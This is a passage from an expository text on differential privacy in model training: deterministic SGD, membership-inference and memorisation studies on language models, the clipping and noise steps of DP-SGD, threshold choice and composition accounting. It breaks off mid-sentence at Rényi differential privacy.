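Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the records in a random order. A computer generates these choices from a seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence, so training is deterministic for anyone who knows the seed.

Developers of open models often publish their seeds so that others can check their work. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used the seed of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, to reconstruct the order in which one stage of training had used 50 billion tokens of text. They then ran that stage again with some documents replaced. An attacker with the seed and all the other records could likewise train once with Mr X's record and once without it, then see which result matches the published model, apart from small differences caused by hardware.

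Keeping the seed secret may not help either. Suppose the hospital uses SGD, starting from w = 0 and taking one patient at a time in a random order. The loss is half the squared error, and each step moves w by 0.1 times the gradient. Without Mr X there are six possible orders, and all of them end at w = 1.892. With him there are 24 orders, which end at eight different values between 1.919 and 2.203. The attacker can always tell whether Mr X's record was there, even when the order can't be worked out, because 1.892 is not among the eight values. If S is the set of those eight values, the inequality again becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, so δ must be 1. This is also true for a network with billions of weights if no model can come from both datasets, whatever the seeds.

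A random starting weight can make the two sets of results overlap. Suppose the hospital draws the starting weight from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Without Mr X, three training steps shrink the standard deviation to 0.054. If Mr X's record comes last, it moves w by about 0.31, almost six times that standard deviation. Going through the three patients a second time would shrink the standard deviation to 0.003. If Mr X had stayed for 500 days, his record would move w by about 50. So the training contains noise, but the size of that noise isn't set according to how far a record can move the model.

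(Strictly speaking, private training on a real computer also gets its noise from a finite number of seeds. The proofs treat the noise as truly random, which is reasonable only if nobody can discover or guess the seed.)

### Random batches alone

Random batches offer some protection, because training might never use Mr X's record. With Poisson subsampling, every record enters each batch independently with probability q. Suppose this is the only randomness. If Mr X's record never enters a batch, the run is identical to one on D′ with the same choices for everyone else. His record can therefore change the probability of any set of models by at most the chance that training ever uses it. After T steps, training satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy with

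δ = 1 − (1 − q)^T.

At q = 0.01, δ is 1% after one step, 63% after 100 steps and 99.996% after 1,000. No proof can give a smaller δ in general. If the record leaves a recognisable trace whenever training uses it, the models with that trace have probability δ on D and zero on D′, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero, however large ε is.

This δ, the chance that training ever uses a given record, is useless as a guarantee. With n records, training uses nδ of them on average. A meaningful guarantee needs δ far below 1/n, which makes that average far below one, so the hospital would almost certainly train on no records at all. Language-model developers usually go through most of their data at least once, so their δ is close to 1. Random batches help with privacy only when combined with noise.

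### Measuring the randomness of SGD

Unlike a least-squares fit, a neural network trained with different seeds can end up with very different weights, and this variation might be large enough to hide one record. Hyland and Tople (2019) tried to measure it in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. On each of four standard datasets (handwritten digits, small photographs, forest types and census incomes), they trained many models with different seeds and with versions of the data that differed in one record. Changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than changing one record.

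They then treated the effect of the seed as if it were Gaussian noise that someone had added to the weights on purpose. Let σ be the standard deviation of that noise, and let Δ be the furthest that one record can move the weights. The standard formula for Gaussian noise then gives

ε = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / σ,

where they set δ to one divided by the square of the number of records. For logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, ε came out between 3.95 and 23.10, depending on the dataset. These figures take Δ from a theorem that limits how far one record can move such a model. Hyland and Tople also tried the largest movement they had actually observed, which lowered the range to between 1.25 and 4.22. No comparable theorem covers neural networks, so there they had only the observed movement, and ε came out above 40. Networks do worse because they have more weights: Δ combines the changes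 in all of them, while σ measures the noise in a typical one.

At ε = 23.10, one record could make an outcome ten billion times more likely, so the top of the range would mean little even if it were proven. The lower values aren't guarantees either, because the experiments measure the largest movement only among the datasets tested, while the definition covers all adjacent datasets. The records that matter most to the definition are unusual ones that nobody thought to test. The noise was also estimated for only one dataset, and the definition has to cover others that could give less noise.

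The Gaussian assumption is just as important. The formula requires noise of the same size in every direction, but changing the random seed might barely affect some combination of weights that one record shifts a lot, and an attacker would look there. Hyland and Tople compared the weights with a Gaussian distribution and found no strong departure from it. But with 50,000 records their δ is 4 in 10 billion, and no practical number of training runs could show how the weights behave in cases that rare.

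Even with perfectly Gaussian weights, the formula is valid only for ε below 1, and all of their values are higher. They acknowledge this, and use the larger values to compare the effect of a record with the effect of the seed. They also assume that the seed stays secret and that the developer has a similar public dataset from which to estimate the noise. Any ε calculated this way depends on all these assumptions. Rather than prove that SGD is private, they had the more modest aim of counting its existing randomness towards the noise that a private method needs, so that the developer could add less noise and keep more accuracy.

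### Breaking the definition and lacking a proof

The deterministic trainer, the trainer with a known seed and the hospital's shuffled SGD are provably not differentially private, but the same claim about ordinary training in general is too simple. For each of these three, we can construct two adjacent datasets and a set S that violate the inequality for every δ below 1.

When a large neural network is trained with a secret random seed, saying that the training isn't differentially private usually means only that nobody has proved a useful bound on ε. The true ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ might be 5 or 5,000, or no finite ε might exist. The developer can't offer a differential privacy guarantee to the people in the training data, but the model doesn't necessarily expose them.

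Researchers have collected much evidence about what models trained without the guarantee reveal. A successful attack can rule out a small ε, but a failed attack doesn't show that a better attack would fail or that other records are safe.

### What language models repeat

Some commercial language models can repeat long stretches of their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained long, nearly word-for-word passages of copyrighted books from such models. One model produced about three quarters of a novel when asked, although most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

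Estimates of how much a model memorizes depend partly on the counting method. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on passages from *The Great Gatsby*. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it reproduced 7% of the passages exactly. Including passages it would produce only some of the time raised this to 21%. Unlike most records, though, a famous novel appears on the internet many times. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, with repeated sequences at higher risk.

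A good model can complete a common phrase it has never seen, so a match with the training data doesn't prove memorization. A fair test also needs similar text from outside the training data. This is like the comparison between D and D′, except that unseen text takes the place of the model trained without the record. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens correctly. It succeeded on 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of comparable unseen passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were good predictions rather than memorized text.

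For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues also compared passages from books with similar text that was not in the training data. For one book, they counted a 50-token passage as memorized if the model's chance of producing it was above about 1 in 10²⁷, because no comparable unseen passage was that likely. Nobody could extract a passage near that threshold by asking for it repeatedly, but its probability is still evidence of memorization. They conclude that a failed extraction is no evidence that the model hasn't memorized the text.

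### Most single records are hard to detect

Membership inference requires less information from the model than extraction does, but it usually works badly on large language models. Researchers often summarize an attack by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier attacks had failed because they used too little compute. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights, so that they could compare models trained on a given text with models that weren't. When the models were trained on each text once, in datasets of the usual size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. For one model, ten passes over the same data raised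 it from 0.57 to 0.80. For many texts, the attack's chance of recognising a member was close to 50%, and its answer could change with the random seed. So the randomness of training does protect many records, though nobody can predict which ones.

Attacks that need less compute do no better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on OLMo 2 models, with members and non-members matched for wording and, where possible, for quality and date. The best reached an average AUC of 0.68. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports one attack that, at a 1% false positive rate, identified members 2.5 times as often as guessing would, but only on the smallest Pythia model. Its advantage shrank on larger ones.

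These are averages, while differential privacy bounds the worst case. The OLMo experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows how widely individual documents can vary around an average. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to choose which document in each pair to train on. The official model, which was trained on neither, served as the comparison. Among documents that were new to the model and included once, training made each token about 2% more likely on average. The included document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But individual documents varied so much that the attack identified only 3.8% of the included documents at a 1% false positive rate. A guarantee of ε = 1 would cap this detection rate at 2.7%.

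Some documents were far more exposed. The attack did much better on short question-and-answer posts when it used a separate threshold for each type of document, and on papers that appeared several times:

| Documents in the training data | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| All types, seen once, one threshold | 3.8% |
| arXiv papers, seen once, own threshold | 5.5% |
| Stack Exchange posts, seen once, own threshold | 52% |
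| arXiv papers, seen 4 times | 41% |
| arXiv papers, seen 8 times | 79% |

The last two figures are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs. A real attacker would also lack the official run that Banaei and colleagues used for comparison. With a model trained from another seed instead, the average detection rate with separate thresholds fell from 16.5% to 8.2%. Still, someone who wrote a short post may be much easier to detect than the headline figure suggests. Shi and colleagues found similar differences between types of data, and curated maths problems were far easier to detect than anything else they tested.

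An attacker who can tell that a record was in the training data can't necessarily extract its text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be members, of which 713 really were, and tried to get the model to produce them. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. This is reassuring for someone who wants to keep the content of a record secret, but less so for a patient in a dataset about one disease, because membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

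One document is usually undetectable, but weak traces also add up across a collection. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of showing that a collection had been in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. About 89% of the average effect remained after the later training that turns the model into a chat assistant. The test needs similar documents that the model has never seen and a closely matched second model, so it would not work for every collection of 13 documents. But dozens of posts by one person are more like the collection than the single document.

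## What do clipping and calibrated noise each do in a single training step?

DP-SGD adds clipping and random noise to every step of ordinary SGD. Clipping limits how much each record can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). They add noise at each step because a record affects the weights within a step only through its gradient, which a developer can easily limit. Nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move the final weights of a neural network, so the simpler method they considered, training normally and adding noise only to the final weights, would need enough noise for the worst case, which would ruin the model.

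One step works like this:

1. Form a batch by including each record independently with probability q.
2. For each record i in the batch, compute its gradient gᵢ at the current weights.
3. Clip each gradient by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add noise drawn from N(0, σ²C²I).
5. Divide the result by a fixed number L, the expected batch size, and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

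Here ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and C is the clipping threshold. With C = 1, clipping does not change a gradient of length 0.5. It shrinks the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points the same way. N(0, σ²C²I) means that every weight gets an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. As Ertan and van Dijk note, setting σ to zero and C to infinity gives ordinary SGD.

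The last instruction uses only the noisy sum, so it is post-processing and can't weaken the guarantee. *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* (2025) makes the same point about more elaborate updates, such as Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each weight. Feeding the noisy gradient into Adam doesn't weaken the guarantee either.

The divisor L must be fixed in advance, because the actual batch size depends on whether Mr X's record is in the batch. Suppose we divide by the actual batch size instead, and a batch holds 100 clipped gradients of length C that all point the same way. Their average also has length C. Adding Mr X's gradient, with length C in the opposite direction, shortens the average to 99C/101, a drop of 2C/101. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of σC/101, so his record moves the result twice as far, relative to the noise, as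 it would with a fixed divisor.

### How far one record can move the sum

The sensitivity of the sum is the largest change that one record can make to it, over all adjacent datasets. Suppose D includes Mr X's record and D′ is the same dataset without it. Suppose also that training starts from the same weights in both cases and that the random choices for everyone else's records are the same. The two sums then differ only if his record is in the batch, and the difference is his clipped gradient, which has length at most C. Under add-or-remove adjacency, the sensitivity is therefore C.

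This argument works only if Mr X's record has no other way to affect the sum. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) explains that all the gradients in a batch must therefore come from the same weights. If training updated the weights after each patient, Mr X's record would also change the gradients of the patients after him.

Under replace adjacency, the change can be as large as 2C, if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions. Fixed-size batches also double the limit, because Mr X's record can enter one only by replacing another record. Van Dijk and Nguyen note that Opacus avoids this by letting the batch size vary at random, though the smaller limit holds only if the attacker doesn't learn the actual size.

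### How much noise hides a change of that size

Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so the only useful information for an attacker is how far the noisy sum lies along the direction of Mr X's gradient. Suppose his clipped gradient has length C, the worst case. An attacker who knows the other records can subtract their gradients, measure the remainder along that direction and divide by C to get a single number, z. This number comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on 0 if his record is absent and on 1 if it is present.

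The privacy loss at z is the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of the two curves:

ℓ(z) = (2z − 1)/(2σ²).

If Mr X's record is in the batch, z has mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The privacy loss then follows a bell curve too, with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². It exceeds ε whenever z is above εσ² + 1/2, and δ has to cover these cases. The set S that comes closest to breaking the definition consists of exactly these values of z, so the smallest δ that works is the probability of S with the record minus e^ε times its probability without it:

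δ(ε) = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ).

Balle and Wang (2018) proved in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that this formula is exact, meaning that Gaussian noise satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if δ is at least the value it gives. A gradient shorter than C only makes the attacker's task harder.

For example, when σ = 1 and ε = 4.38, the first term is Φ(−3.88), or about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵. The second term is e^4.38 (about 80) times Φ(−4.88), or about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is 10⁻⁵, so a noise multiplier of 1 gives ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

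The formula that Hyland and Tople used comes from an older, simpler rule, which Abadi and colleagues quote for a single step:

σ ≥ √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, for ε below 1.

The proof of this rule omits the second term of the exact formula and replaces the first with an approximation. The table compares the rule with the exact formula at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Noise multiplier σ | Exact ε | ε from the older rule |
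|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

Where the rule is valid, it adds more noise than necessary. As ε approaches 1, it gives σ = 4.84, although 3.73 is enough and would cut the variance of the noise by about 40%. For large ε, the rule adds too little noise. A developer who used it to aim for ε = 10 would set σ to 0.484, and the true δ would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the target. Balle and Wang showed that the error gets worse as ε grows, because the rule's σ shrinks in proportion to 1/ε, while the σ needed shrinks only in proportion to 1/√ε.

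The table also shows how ε depends on the choice of adjacency. Noise with standard deviation C gives ε = 4.4 under add-or-remove adjacency. Under replacement adjacency, the sensitivity is 2C, so the same noise is half as large relative to the sensitivity, and ε rises to 10.

These figures are for a single step that is certain to use Mr X's record if it is in the dataset. Real training takes thousands of steps, and their privacy losses accumulate, but most of the random batches leave his record out.

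### One unusual patient, four ways

Suppose the hospital is again predicting the length of a patient's stay as y = wx, and the current weight is w = 2. The batch has four ordinary patients, each with a severity score of 1, who stayed for 1.4, 2.4, 1.2 and 2.5 days. With half the squared error as the loss, each gradient is the prediction minus the actual stay: 0.6, −0.4, 0.8 and −0.5. These add up to 0.5. Mr X also has a score of 1 but stayed for 12 days, so his gradient is −10.

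Let C = 1 and σ = 1, so that any noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what an attacker who knows the other four records would see. The error rate is the lowest the attacker can achieve with false positives and false negatives equally common.

| Method | Sum without Mr X | Sum with Mr X | Attacker's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | −9.5 | 0 |
| Clipping only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
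| Noise only | 0.5 + noise | −9.5 + noise | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Both | 0.5 + noise | −0.5 + noise | 31% |

The attacker knows that the sum would be 0.5 without Mr X. Without clipping or noise, the sum is −9.5, so the attacker knows he was there. Clipping reduces his effect from 10 to 1, which changes the sum to −0.5, but the attacker can still tell with certainty that he was there because the step is deterministic once the batch is fixed.

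Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, also state that clipping "does not provide any formal privacy guarantees on its own". Clipping can still defeat weak attacks. The researchers tried a standard attack that plants altered pictures in the training data and looks for their effect on the model. On a dataset of clothing images, with clipping and no noise, they could use this attack to show only that ε was at least 0.11, even though no finite ε holds. Most such attacks rely on records with very large gradients, which clipping shrinks. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed an attack that shifts the model in a direction where it normally varies little, so that even a small shift is noticeable.

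With noise only, the two possible sums are ten standard deviations apart. For this pair of datasets, ε is about 92 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and it is larger for other pairs. The hospital could raise the standard deviation to 10, which would hide Mr X's 12-day stay about as well as the setup in the last row of the table. But a patient who stayed for 102 days would have a gradient of −100 and again stand out by ten standard deviations. Squared error has no largest gradient, so some possible record would stand out at any noise level the hospital chose.

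van Dijk and Nguyen point out that this problem affects every strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards at least as sharply as some parabola everywhere. Theorists often avoid it by assuming that the gradients have a known limit. For deep networks, as Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) explain in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, such a limit is usually unknown and may be impossible to compute, because it would have to hold for every possible record and every possible setting of the weights. Some models have a built-in limit and can do without clipping, but for the rest clipping supplies one.

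With both clipping and noise, the two possible sums are one standard deviation apart, and the attacker is wrong 31% of the time whether Mr X stayed for 12 days or 12,000.

The noise is large compared with the signal in this batch's gradients. If the noise is 0.7, the noisy sum with Mr X is 0.2. Dividing by L = 5 gives 0.04, and a learning rate of 0.1 then moves w from 2 to 1.996. Ordinary SGD would have moved it to 2.19. In a batch of 1,000 records, the noise in the sum would still have a standard deviation of 1, but the clipped gradients could add up to 1,000. Dividing by L would reduce the noise's standard deviation to 0.001. DP-SGD therefore works much better with large batches.

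### Why clipping the average is a poor substitute

Developers of ordinary models also clip gradients, because an occasional huge one can destabilise training. Abadi and colleagues note that clipping after averaging is usually enough for this purpose. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) calls this "non-DP" clipping and distinguishes it from DP-SGD, which clips each gradient before averaging. Averaging first is also easier to program, since the software never needs the separate gradients.

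Clipping the average limits the size of the update, but one record can still control its direction. Suppose a batch has 1,000 records, C = 1 and the average gradient without Mr X is −1. If his gradient is 2,000, the average becomes +1. Clipping changes neither value, so his record moves the result by 2, or 2C. The noise must therefore have a standard deviation of 2σC.

With per-example clipping, one record changes the sum by at most C, and so changes the average over L = 1,000 records by at most C/1,000. The noise in the average then needs a standard deviation of σC/1,000. Clipping the average instead requires 2,000 times as much noise for the same guarantee, and the useful part of the update is no larger. A bigger batch doesn't help, because a large enough gradient can reverse an average over any number of records.

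Clipping a whole batch makes more sense when the batch itself needs protection. *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) considers federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train on their own data and send only updates to a central server. It gives the same sensitivities, 2C for a clipped batch and C for clipped examples. Clipping a client's whole batch hides whether that client took part, while clipping each example hides a single record. The paper reports that both methods can reach similar accuracy, but that clipping the batch takes more rounds of communication. The server combines updates from many clients, which dilutes the noise in a way that averaging within one client's batch can't.

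Another reason to clip the average is to keep batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use to rescale the signals inside the network according to the average over the batch. With batch normalisation, every record affects every other record's gradient, so the argument that per-example clipping limits the sensitivity to C no longer holds. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) clipped the average for this reason in *Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*. ResNet-18, a standard network, then learned to classify small photographs, which it had failed to do with per-example clipping. They proved the same guarantee for both methods at a given σ, but with batch clipping they don't divide the noise by the batch size. The network could still learn with this larger noise because σ was small in their experiments, and they acknowledge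 that the privacy was therefore weak.

### What clipping does to the model

Noise pushes the weights in random directions, so its effects partly cancel over many steps, but clipping can push them in the same wrong direction every time. Chen and colleagues give a simple example, in which training looks for the number x that minimizes the average of half the squared distance to three values, −3, −3 and 9. The best answer is their mean, x = 1, where the gradients are 4, 4 and −8 and cancel out. With C = 1 they become 1, 1 and −1, with an average of 1/3, so the next step moves x below 1. It keeps falling until it reaches −2.5, where clipping shrinks the gradient for 9 from −11.5 to −1, which cancels the other two gradients of 0.5 each.

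In the second example, the values are −3 and 3, and the best answer is 0. Everywhere between −2 and 2, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1. They cancel, so training can stop anywhere in that range.

How much the bias from clipping matters depends on how the individual gradients are distributed. Chen and colleagues proved that clipped gradients still point in a useful direction on average if the individual gradients spread symmetrically around their mean. On two real datasets, the gradients were lopsided at the start of private training but soon became roughly symmetric. This helps explain why DP-SGD often works even when C is so small that it clips almost every gradient. They also proposed adding some noise before clipping to make the gradients more symmetric, which reduces the bias but adds random variation. This earlier noise doesn't count towards the privacy guarantee.

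Without an assumption of symmetry, some error can remain however long training runs. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) proved in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* that clipped SGD can reduce the length of the average gradient to roughly the smaller of s and s²/C, where s is the typical distance between one record's gradient and the average gradient, and C is the clipping threshold. They also proved that in the worst case it can get no lower. Smaller steps don't remove this error, but a larger C reduces it.

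A larger C also means more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2026) analyses the two effects together and shows how to balance them. Earlier proofs of this type let C grow with the number of steps, which Khah and colleagues point out doesn't suit private training, since the noise would grow too.

The bias can also affect some groups more than others. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) notes that if a minority's records tend to have longer gradients, a single threshold removes more of what the model could learn from them. It proposes a smoother form of clipping to reduce this effect.

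### Choosing the threshold

The noise and the sensitivity are both proportional to C, so the guarantee depends on σ but not on C. The choice of threshold therefore affects only how well the model learns. In the hospital's batch, C = 10 would leave every gradient intact, but the noise would have a standard deviation of 10, while the four ordinary patients' gradients sum to 0.5. With C = 0.1, the noise would shrink to 0.1, but every gradient would become either 0.1 or −0.1. The four ordinary patients' gradients would then cancel out, and information about the size of the errors would be lost.

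Once C is below the length of every gradient, lowering it further shrinks the whole update, including the noise. A higher learning rate cancels this out. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, use a related idea to remove the need to tune C. They rescale every gradient, long or short, to roughly the same length and then tune only the learning rate.

Setting C to fit the gradients uses the private data again. Suppose the hospital sets C to the median gradient length in each batch. The four ordinary gradients have a median length of 0.55, and adding Mr X raises it to 0.6, which also raises the standard deviation of the noise by 9%. In a network with a million weights, each step adds a million draws of noise. An attacker who knows the other gradients can subtract them and measure the standard deviation of what is left to within about 0.1%, so a 9% change would be obvious. Setting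 C to the length of the longest gradient would be even worse, because Mr X would raise it from 0.8 to 10.

Some methods avoid the problem by setting C without using the private data. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey, covers several of them, including one that lowers C steadily to half its starting value and another that sets it from gradient lengths on public data. Nguyen and colleagues use public data to give each layer its own threshold. But each layer then counts as a separate noisy release, so with the same σ, a 16-layer network has a μ four times as large as it would with a single threshold.

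Other methods measure the private gradients and add noise to the measurement. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) treats all the data on one person's device as a single record. Each device reports whether its update was shorter than C, and the server adds noise to the count. If more than half were shorter, the server lowers C slightly, and otherwise it raises it, so C follows the median update length. A rough count is enough, so this step uses little of the privacy budget. With 100 devices per round and an overall noise multiplier of 1, the noise on the updates has to rise by 0.5% to keep the same overall guarantee. On five of six tasks, this method did as well as the best fixed threshold found by trial and error. *DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) gets more detail from a private histogram of gradient lengths.

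*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets similar information without a separate measurement. The noise can hide a gradient of length up to C, so a shorter gradient leaves room for extra entries, which SlaClip uses to record how much length was left over. If C = 1 and the gradient has length 0.6, the extra entries can have a combined length of up to 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The extended gradient is never longer than C, so the sensitivity and the noise on the weights stay the same. The noisy sums of the extra entries show roughly how the gradient lengths are distributed, and SlaClip uses this to set the next threshold.

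At equal privacy, SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy in every setting that Zou and colleagues tested. It avoids the privacy loss from a separate count, but that can explain little of this result if the loss is as low as 0.5%. More likely, SlaClip does well because it can respond to changes in the whole distribution of gradient lengths, such as the many very short gradients late in training, whereas the older method always targets the median.

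A third approach, from *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026), adjusts C using only a statistic of the model's current weights. Those weights are already differentially private, so the adjustment is post-processing and uses no extra privacy budget. But the algorithm as written divides by the actual batch size, which the standard analysis it relies on doesn't cover.

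AdaClip treats each weight separately. According to *DP-MacAdam*, a 2026 paper on a related method, AdaClip subtracts a running estimate of the average gradient and divides each entry by an estimate of how much that entry varies. It then clips the result to length 1, adds noise and reverses the first two operations, so weights whose gradients barely vary receive less noise.

An adaptive threshold doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. Shulgin and Richtárik (2024), in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping*, proved that following a fixed quantile, such as the median, causes a bias like that of a fixed C. In the example with −3, −3 and 9, the bias is even larger. At x = 1 the median gradient length is 4, so the clipped gradients are 4, 4 and −4, and x again moves away from the right answer. As x approaches −3, the gradients of the two nearby records shrink, which lowers the median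 and so shrinks the clipped gradient from the 9 too. Training ends at −3, the same answer as without the third record, whereas with a fixed threshold of 1 it stopped at −2.5.

Shulgin and Richtárik showed that changing the quantile and the step size over time can control this bias. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* extends the analysis to data in which very large gradients are common. The 2026 work finds that a suitable schedule makes training without privacy noise converge almost as fast as theory allows. When privacy noise is added, a higher quantile reduces the bias but raises C and therefore the noise, so the developer faces the same trade-off as with a fixed threshold.

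## How do thousands of noisy steps add up to one guarantee?

With a noise multiplier of 4, a single step of DP-SGD has an ε of 0.93 at δ = 10⁻⁵ if it is certain to use Mr X's record. Training takes thousands of steps, and the developer needs one ε and δ for all of them together. For 10,000 such steps with small random batches, a simple calculation gives an ε of about 14,000, and the best available method gives less than 1. Both are valid upper limits on ε for the same algorithm.

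### Basic and advanced composition

Composition rules combine the privacy losses of separate steps. In the simplest rule, basic composition, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values, so T steps that each satisfy (ε, δ) together satisfy (Tε, Tδ). For example, someone who answers the coin-flip survey twice, with fresh coins each time, is nine times as likely to say "yes" both times when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no". Each answer has an ε of ln 3, so the pair has an ε of 2 ln 3, or ln 9. The rule also holds when later steps depend on earlier results, as in training, where each gradient depends on the current weights.

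Basic composition assumes that every step goes as badly as possible for Mr X. In fact the noise often misleads the attacker, and some steps make his presence look less likely than before. For small ε, the average privacy loss per step is at most about ε²/2. The random variation around that average partly cancels out, so it grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Advanced composition makes use of this. In the form given by Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, T steps together satisfy differential privacy with

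ε_total = ε · √(2T ln(1/δ′)) + T · ε · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

and δ_total = Tδ + δ′, where the developer can choose any δ′ above zero. The table compares the two rules for steps with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.

| Steps | Basic composition | Advanced composition, δ′ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 22 |

After 10,000 steps, the basic rule would let Mr X's record make an outcome e¹⁰⁰ times more likely, which is no protection at all.

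### Amplification by subsampling

A record that isn't in a batch loses nothing in that step. With Poisson subsampling, Mr X's record enters each batch with probability q. Suppose a step satisfies (ε, δ) when it is certain to use his record, and let p be the probability of some set of results without him. With random batches, the probability of that set on the dataset that includes him is at most

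(1 − q) · p + q · (e^ε · p + δ) = (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · p + qδ.

The step therefore has an ε of ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and a δ of qδ, and a similar argument covers the opposite direction. This effect, called amplification by subsampling, reduces the ε of one step from 0.93 to 0.015 when q = 0.01 and σ = 4. With σ = 1, it reduces ε from 4.4 to 0.58, a much smaller proportional reduction, because a step that does use the record reveals much more. In both cases δ falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷.

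This reduction depends on the attacker not knowing which batches included Mr X, so it no longer applies if the developer publishes the batches or a seed that reproduces them.

### The whole algorithm

DP-SGD needs a dataset of N records, a loss function, a learning rate η, a clipping threshold C, a noise multiplier σ, a sampling probability q, a number of steps T and a value for δ. The full procedure is:

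1. Fix the divisor L, usually at the expected batch size qN, and draw random starting weights w₀.
2. For each step t from 1 to T, sample a batch, compute its clipped and noisy gradient sum at the weights w₍t₋₁₎ as described earlier, and divide by L to get gₜ. Then set wₜ = w₍t₋₁₎ − η · gₜ.
3. Output the final weights w_T, along with δ and the ε that a privacy accountant calculates from q, σ, T and δ.

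The clipping threshold, the learning rate and the number of weights don't affect ε. The records don't either, so a developer can calculate ε before training starts. Most developers choose a target ε and δ, then find the smallest σ that meets them. Abadi and colleagues fixed the number of steps and the privacy settings in advance, because choosing them during training requires more careful accounting.

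### The moments accountant

Advanced composition uses only the ε and δ of each step, and so ignores the fact that the noise is Gaussian. Abadi and colleagues used this fact in their moments accountant. It tracks the privacy loss ℓ, the logarithm of how much more likely a result is with Mr X's record than without it. For a range of positive numbers λ, it calculates

K(λ) = ln E[e^(λℓ)],

where E is the average over the results of training with his record. (The accountant also checks the two datasets the other way round and uses the larger value.) The values of K for the separate steps simply add up. At the end, the chance that the total loss exceeds ε is at most e^(K(λ) − λε), because e^(λℓ) can't often be far above its average. Setting this equal to δ gives

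ε = (K(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ,

and the accountant picks the λ that makes ε smallest.

In their main comparison, Abadi and colleagues used q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 training steps. When q is small, each step adds about q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1) · λ(λ + 1)/2 to K. At λ = 19, the total over all steps is about 12.4, including some smaller terms. Since ln(1/δ) is 11.5, ε is (12.4 + 11.5)/19, or 1.26. The strong composition theorem, another name for advanced composition, gave them an ε of 9.34. After 40,000 steps, ε was 2.55 by their method and 24.22 by strong composition.

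Smaller batches use less of the privacy budget per epoch, or pass through the data, because the privacy loss per step is proportional to q². Halving q divides that loss by four but only doubles the number of steps in an epoch. However, smaller batches also make the noise larger compared with the gradients.

### Rényi differential privacy and privacy loss distributions

Rényi differential privacy, introduced by Ilya Mironov in 2017, turned this method into a definition of its own. It limits the Rényi divergence between the results with and without the record. If P and Q are the two distributions, the divergence of order a is

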